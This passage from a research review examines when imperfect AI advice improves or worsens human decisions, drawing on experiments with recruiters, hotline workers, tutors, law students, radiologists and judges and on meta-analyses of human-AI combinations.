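Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's advantage to experienced recruiters. Recruiters who reported considerable experience gained about three points from the 75% AI and one from the 85% AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 and 2.5 points. But each of these four gains is smaller than its margin of error. With the near-perfect AI, less experienced recruiters gained 17 points and experienced recruiters gained 11, apparently because experienced recruiters were more willing to overrule it.

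All three AIs were more accurate than the recruiters working alone, so the experiment can't be used to locate the break-even point. It does cast doubt on one assumption behind the break-even formula.

### When effort depends on the model

The break-even formula assumes that a person's unaided accuracy, h, stays the same whatever model they have. In Dell'Acqua's theory, a recruiter can either make an effort, which always reveals the right answer, or rely on the AI's signal. They make the effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt. They are always right with a useless AI, because they always make the effort, and with a perfect AI, because its signal is always correct. With any AI in between, they skip the effort in some cases where the signal looks strong but is wrong.

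Under these assumptions, any imperfect AI lowers accuracy, but only because people who make an effort are always right. If effort only makes them more likely to be right, a more accurate model can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time when they concentrate and 65% when they don't, and accepts half of the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right 75% of the time, they concentrate and make the right decision in 77.5% of cases. If it is right 85% of the time, they don't concentrate and make the right decision in 75% of cases.

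The model's break-even accuracy would also rise, from 80% with h fixed at 80% to 95% for someone who relaxes as soon as they have a good model, because the model would have to make up for the lost effort.

A two-step experiment could miss this loss. If the person also puts less effort into their first answers, those will be right 65% of the time, and the 85%-accurate model will seem to raise accuracy by ten points when it actually lowers it by five. To detect the loss, the experiment would need a separate group that never has the model.

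A weaker model can instead help if it is visibly imperfect and this makes people concentrate harder than they would alone, which raises h. The extra ten seconds might suggest that this happened, but the recruiters' results are too imprecise to show whether it did.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

Recruiters saw little that the AI couldn't have used, but call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have both the call and the county's records on the family. They use these to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses the records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

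Some time later the county discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the inputs, often by putting zeros in place of the values in the records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and recalculated scores.

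The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but for calls with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. They also overrode the tool more often when it was wrong. They did not investigate 43% of the calls it mistakenly flagged as mandatory, compared with 34% of all the calls it flagged as mandatory.

The workers seem to have been better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory flag about equally often, whatever score they saw. Workers reacted clearly to scores that were too high only at the top of the scale.

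The investigation results suggest that the workers had good reasons. Among investigated calls in the same 11-to-15 range, the agency opened a case for the family in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records, where the information was correct, and that they had learned the job without a score. The study is good evidence that trained people can catch a fault in a tool's inputs, but such faults are easier to catch than ordinary mistakes because the worker can find the correct information in the file. When the inputs are right and the score is still wrong, the same file may mislead the worker too, much as age and previous offences led both COMPAS and lay people to wrong predictions in the reoffending experiments.

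A "wrong" score here also means one that differed from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it was wrong about the child. The study therefore shows that workers accepted faulty scores less readily than correctly displayed ones. It does not show how accurate the tool was, or how accurate the workers would have been without it.

### Expert knowledge and mistakes that are easy to check

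Professional experience alone doesn't guarantee this kind of selectiveness. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific. After a short lesson on effective praise, participants judged whether tutors' messages to students met the standard. In most conditions they saw answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, on cases chosen so that it was right on 16 of every 20. The table compares working alone with seeing only the AI's answer.

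| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Errors where the AI was right: alone | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors where the AI was right: with the AI | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong: alone | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong: with the AI | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Tutors rejected more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, than the other participants did. Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors lost some of the benefit of AI help by overriding correct advice. However, the two groups' gains from AI help did not differ significantly (p = 0.34). The tutors were also no more accurate than the others when working alone, so their confidence on this task may have exceeded their expertise. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

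Seeing the AI's answer raised tutors' accuracy by 4.5 percentage points when that answer was right and lowered it by 14.4 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the AI would have to be right more than about 76% of the time to help tutors overall. For the Prolific participants, the threshold is about 71%.

Both estimates are close to both the 70% from automation research and these people's own accuracy, so they can't show which of the two matters. They are slightly above the people's own accuracy because both groups accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice. Tutors adopted the AI's answer in about 18% of the cases where it could have corrected them and about 30% of those where it could have misled them. Each person saw only four wrong answers per condition, so the estimates could be far off.

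Law students did better with an AI whose mistakes were easier to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. A court can then rule for the company that is suing, but only if the company's paperwork meets certain requirements. In the experiment, 66 law students each checked 12 cases against seven requirements. Some worked alone, and others had an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1, which gave a recommendation on each requirement and linked it to passages in the case file.

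Students were about five percentage points more accurate with the assistant and took a quarter less time. When checking the date of the last payment, for example, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. On six of the seven requirements, assisted students were more accurate than unaided students and the assistant alone. Their lead over the assistant was only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not establish that it was statistically significant.

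Assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they missed some that unaided students avoided. They could look up a quotation on the page and see whether it gave the date. In the tutoring experiment, written reasons couldn't settle whether praise was effective, which is more a matter of judgment. The reasons made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, with no significant effect on accuracy.

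Court staff might check less carefully than the students did, because the court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case and the students had up to ten. But staff know the work better. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so the experiment doesn't show how a weak assistant would affect decisions.

### Radiologists who come to agree and judges who don't

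People who use a model at work have months to change their minds about it, unlike participants in a short session. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none.

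The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it, and the follow-up scans don't show which. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI hadn't, radiologist and AI both found no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots. Patient mortality did not change, even though each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled.

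Experiments with radiologists allow cleaner comparisons. Bernstein and colleagues' analysis covered only five radiologists, but *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 159 radiologists each read 60 chest X-ray cases, 15 under each of four conditions: with or without an AI's estimate, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Comparing the same radiologist's readings with and without the AI can show who gains from it. But the experiment varied whether radiologists saw the AI's estimate, not how accurate the estimate was, so it can't show how much worse the AI could be and still help.

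*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence from courts and reports that judges, at least in Virginia, seem to have become less responsive to risk tools over time. It also describes the first randomised trial of such a tool in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of false alarms and misses in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them.

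Like any agreement rate, the 70% probably overstates the tool's influence. The researchers who ran the trial also found that the tool's recommendations would have been wrong more often than the judges' own decisions. If that's right, the formula predicts little or no benefit unless judges can tell which recommendations to reject.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues in which some of the 62 judges apparently made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. A tool could therefore be accurate enough to help the judges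 who did worse but not those who did better.

A tool can also fail to help because hardly anyone uses it. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges and eight other officials about a tool meant to inform sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, including some who strongly supported risk assessment in general. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the display to a small box. For people at low or high risk, the box reads "Additional Information", as a prompt to order a background report. For everyone else, it reads "NA". Counties already had their own practices for ordering these reports, and judges had received little useful information about the tool. In an early analysis, the commission found no effect on sentences.

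Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but she expects that those who did knew more than most about such tools. If judges accept none of a tool's advice, its accuracy doesn't affect theirs, so there is no break-even accuracy above which the tool starts to help.

### What records of real decisions leave out

Court records also make it hard to measure judges' accuracy. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 15 of them. The judge was right about the other 45, but nobody knows what the 40 people in jail would have done if released. If all of them would have reoffended, the judge was right 85% of the time. If none would have, the judge was right 45% of the time. A tool that is right 70% of the time could therefore be anywhere from 25 percentage points more accurate than this judge to 15 points less accurate.

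Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, reduced it by studying a court that assigns cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would jail, so researchers can see how such defendants behave. The researchers still had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The hotline study has a similar gap, because researchers can see whether a family needed help only when workers investigate the call.

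A decision may also depend on more than a prediction. A judge who sends a low-risk defendant to prison for a serious crime may agree with the risk score and still think the crime deserves punishment. A hotline worker may drop a worrying call because the agency has no one free to investigate. Counting such decisions as rejected advice would make professionals look worse at judging a model than they are.

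Even with complete outcomes, these deployments could show only how well people do with the model they have. Dell'Acqua randomised accuracy, but the courts and hospitals described here did not, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a field trial that gave call workers wrong scores would be unethical. Software updates could be a safer way to vary accuracy. A hospital that replaces its AI with a more accurate version could give it to a random half of its radiologists first and compare the two groups. Such a trial would reveal little about models bad enough to do harm, because the weaker version would be one the hospital already trusted.

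## What the studies show when they are pooled

One experiment usually tests one or two models on one task, so it can't show whether a break-even accuracy holds for other models and tasks. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure performance in different ways, researchers first convert the results to a common scale. The scale used here is Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about five points.

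### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate standard deviations. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effects because many had several conditions or measures.

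People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The break-even formula shows how both results can hold. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time works with a weak AI on one task and a strong AI on another. Suppose also that they accept 34% of correct advice and 20% of incorrect advice, the pooled rates in *Beyond AI advice*, and that their errors are independent of the AI's.

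| AI accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 80% | 75.4% | +5.4 points | −4.6 points |
| Average of both tasks | 72.9% | +2.9 points | −2.1 points |

The person makes better decisions with either AI than alone, but rejects so much of the strong AI's good advice that they do much worse than that AI would by itself. The real experiments show the same pattern when Vaccaro and colleagues split them by whether the human or the AI did better alone.

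| Better alone | Effects | g compared with people alone | g compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| People | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The two figures in the last row are equal because people alone are the baseline for both.

In that row, people gained on average from AI that performed worse than they did (0.39, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.58). If they had accepted right and wrong advice equally often, an AI less accurate than they were would have lowered their accuracy. The break-even in these experiments must therefore usually have been below people's own performance, though the average doesn't show how far below.

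Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. In the invented example, the last column changes from a gain to a loss even though the acceptance rates are the same in both rows, so that change doesn't require better decisions about when to trust the AI. The size of the gain from weaker AI gives their idea more support. It is about a tenth of the gain from stronger AI in the example, but about half in the pooled experiments. Either people were more selective than in the example, or most of the weaker AIs were only slightly worse than the people they advised.

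An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. People's accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and from 81% to 90% on pictures of birds. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, they must have accepted at least 65% of the right advice about birds and at most 22% of the wrong advice to gain that much. Their break-even accuracy would then be at most 49%. Some participants read how accurate the AI was on particular types of case, which may have helped them reject its mistakes.

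Results varied widely around the averages. In 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. Compared with whichever did better alone, the average effect of combining people with AI was g = −0.53 on tasks with two possible answers and 0.11 on tasks with several. One possible explanation for the difference is that wrong advice is easier to reject when there are more options, but the tasks also differed in other ways. People with AI did better than people alone on both types of task (g = 0.56 and 0.70, respectively).

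### Newer experiments with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the earlier analysis for generative AI. AI agents keep it up to date by searching for new papers, selecting those that qualify and extracting the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

The results are similar. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20.

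Weaker AI looks less helpful in this analysis than in the earlier one. People with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than the people, but not when the people were stronger. The newer analysis also includes measures such as speed and creative quality. It excludes simple predictive models and invented AI predictions, which rules out most of the speed-dating, income and reoffending experiments, so its results provide little direct evidence about them.

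The automated method adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI, from a different company, re-examined further samples of 30. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and different AI systems may make the same mistakes.

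Both analyses suggest that dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having people review AI advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had larger gains. The earlier analysis had only three such experiments. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), an AI classified the images it expected to judge better than a person would and passed the rest to people. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI. People in such a system don't have to recognise bad advice, but the AI has to predict when a person will do better.

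### Explanations in the pooled results

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw AI predictions with explanations did better than people working alone. They did not find that adding explanations improved performance over showing only the predictions.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools data from 4,589 participants to compare explained advice with unaided decisions. Alufaisan and colleagues pointed out that this kind of comparison doesn't isolate what the explanation adds.

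Like the analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in conditions with explanations and 0.65 in conditions without. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. About two-thirds of the effects involved an AI that outperformed people. With such an AI, an explanation should improve people's results even if it only persuades them to agree. The lack of difference therefore suggests that the explanations in these experiments, on average, neither persuaded people much nor helped them catch many mistakes.

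*AutoAnalysis* found the opposite for generative AI, where gains were larger when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). This may be because generative AI gives reasons that are easier to use than a bar chart of feature weights. But the experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks, and the researchers tested many such differences without correcting for the number of tests. None of these analyses estimates the effect of explanations separately at different levels of AI accuracy, so they can't show whether explanations change the break-even point.

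### What became of the 70% figure

In 2012, Rein and colleagues revisited the 70% break-even from automation research. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, software that warns of aircraft coming too close together, was accurate enough to show on the main radar display. Rein and colleagues kept nine of the studies Wickens and Dixon had used, added three, and dropped several others that had no comparable unaided condition or had averaged results across aids of different reliability.

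They also replaced Wickens and Dixon's scores, which depended on statistical significance, with Cohen's d. Across 34 comparisons, the line that fitted best was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The regression line crosses zero effect at a reliability of 65%, close to the earlier estimate of 70%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects.

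The individual results show why the estimate is so uncertain. The next table groups them by reliability and separates two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues from the other ten. One of the two is the experiment with the gauge and the drifting target, and the other is a drone simulation. A negative effect means people did worse with the aid.

| Reliability of the aid | Effects in the two studies by Dixon and Wickens's group | Effects in the ten other studies |
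|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.37 to 0.37 (4 comparisons) | none |
| 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 (4) | none |
| 67–71% | none | 0.00 to 3.23 (6) |
| 75–83% | −0.33 and −0.02 (2) | 0.13 to 2.46 (9) |
| 88–98% | none | 0.00 to 6.46 (9) |

Every negative effect comes from that one group, which also ran every test of an aid that was less than 67% accurate. In its drone simulation, even an aid that was right 80% of the time brought no benefit. In the other ten studies, no aid lowered performance, including some that were right only 67% of the time. So the line seems to cross zero at 65% because it is fitted to two sets of experiments with different results. The break-even point may be above 80% in that group's experiments and is below 67% in the others, if there is one at all. Rein and colleagues note that they couldn't have estimated a break-even point without the two studies.

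They also found a problem with reliability, which depends on how many easy cases are counted. The Conflict Probe was right about many pairs of aircraft that were never going to come close. Its reliability was above 72%, the top of the interval, when they counted a large set of these pairs, and below 39%, the bottom, when they counted none. Precision avoids this problem because it counts only warnings, but it showed no reliable relationship with how much an aid helped.

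Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing another task. It looked at a different outcome, how people responded to the alarm. They could follow it blindly, ignore it or, in some studies, check it against other information.

People followed an alarm's warnings without checking them about seven percentage points more often for each ten-point increase in the alarm's precision. They trusted its silence without checking about nine points more often for each ten-point increase in the share of silences that were correct. They checked less accurate alarms more often. The figures on checking are less certain than those on blind trust because only three articles reported how often people checked warnings, and only two reported how often they checked silences.

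Schuler pooled what people did rather than how well they performed, so these results neither support nor contradict a 70% break-even. They suggest that a poor alarm may do less damage when people can look up the truth, because they can then reject wrong warnings, but checking takes time from the other task. In Schuler's own experiments, some people accepted lower accuracy in detecting threats to concentrate on a tracking task. An aid could therefore be useful to them even if it lowered their accuracy on the task it was meant to help with.

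### How much of the gap people close

Most experiments on machine learning advice report accuracy, so their results can be compared without standardising them. If h is unaided accuracy, a is model accuracy and t is assisted accuracy, then:

share of the gap closed = (t − h)/(a − h)

A share of 0 means that people gained nothing from a better model, a share of 1 means that they matched it, and a share above 1 means that they beat it. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, the share is their acceptance rate.

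The ratio does not measure a gain when the model is less accurate than the person, so the last column of the table describes the result in those cases.

| Experiment | Unaided | Model | Assisted | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, prediction only | 51.1% | 87% | 61.9% | 0.30 |
| Lai and Tan, prediction and stated accuracy | 51.1% | 87% | 74.6% | 0.65 |
| Dell'Acqua, best AI | 72% | 99% | 85% | 0.48 |
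| He and colleagues | 43% | 70% | 54% | 0.41 |
| *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* | 53% | 80% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Cabrera and colleagues, hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 0.78 |
| Dell'Acqua, middle AI | 72% | 85% | 74% | 0.15 |
| *AI Knows Best?*, tutors | 69.6% | 80% | 70.3% | 0.07 |
| *AI Knows Best?*, Prolific participants | 71.4% | 80% | 74.2% | 0.33 |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | 73% | 80% | 79% | 0.86 |
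| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 76% | 80% | 81% | 1.25 |
| Dell'Acqua, weakest AI | 72% | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Behzad and colleagues, prediction only | 78% | 80% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Behzad and colleagues, prediction and confidence | 78% | 80% | 82.5% | 2.25 |
| *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 3.50 |
| Cabrera and colleagues, birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | model weaker, **helped** |
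| Li and Steyvers, weakest AI | 57% | 55% | 78% | model weaker, **helped** |
| *Who Should I Trust* | 72% | 70% | 72% | model weaker, no change |
| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | 61.9% | 60% | 61% | model weaker, no clear change |
| Dixon and colleagues, alarm with misses | 93% | 60% | 89% | model weaker, lower but not clearly |
| Dixon and colleagues, alarm with false alarms | 93% | 60% | 82% | model weaker, harmed |

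The accuracies for the study by Dixon and colleagues are estimates from its published detection scores. The weakest classifier in the noisy-image experiments by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also helped people who were more accurate than it was.

Where the model was more accurate than unaided people by at least ten percentage points, people using its advice closed between 7% and 78% of the gap, with a median of about 45%. People can gain little from even very good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people had an aid with a d′ of 3, which would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. They did little better than the least efficient models of combining two judgments predict, whereas pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently.

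No single accuracy threshold separates the models that helped from those that did harm. Two models helped despite being less accurate than their users, and they were right 73% and 55% of the time, while the alarm that clearly did harm was right 60% of the time. The two alarms were 33 percentage points less accurate than the people using them, a far larger deficit than in any other row, and those people were also doing a second task.

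### Why these comparisons can mislead

The share of the gap closed is unreliable when the gap between the accuracy of people working alone and the AI's is small. In the beer review experiment, people working alone were right 82% of the time in the main study but 87% in a pilot. Against the 82% figure, the AI was slightly more accurate than people, and its help raised their accuracy by three and a half times the gap. Against the 87% figure, the AI was less accurate than people but still raised their accuracy by two points.

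Comparing experiments on the same subject can also mislead. In the two hotel review experiments, people had similar unaided accuracy, but those with the 73% model ended up more accurate than those who saw only the predictions of the 87% model. The experiments used different models and participants and showed people different information, so this result doesn't establish that a weaker model is better for judging hotel reviews.

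Researchers often choose the cases, too, as Bogani and colleagues and Behzad and colleagues did. This keeps the model's accuracy the same for every participant, but the model's mistakes in those cases may be easier or harder to spot than the ones people would see in practice.

Chance errors in measuring people's unaided accuracy can also create a false link between a model's lead over people and the gain from its advice. Suppose people and a model are both right 70% of the time and advice changes nothing. If an experiment happens to measure unaided accuracy as 67%, the model appears three points better than people and seems to raise their accuracy by three points. If it measures 73%, the model appears worse and seems to do harm. A plot of the gain against the model's lead would then cross zero where the model is as accurate as people, purely because of these errors. The same errors should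 have reduced the apparent gain from weaker AI in the 2024 meta-analysis, so they can't explain why it was positive.

Publication bias could explain some of the reported gain over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments tended to report larger gains (p = 0.002), as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. *AutoAnalysis* shows the same pattern (p < 0.001), although a second test found no sign of missing experiments. Neither analysis found clear evidence of this bias in the comparison with the person or the model alone, whichever did better. If experiments in which a weak model did harm are less likely to be published, the break-even point will look lower than it is.
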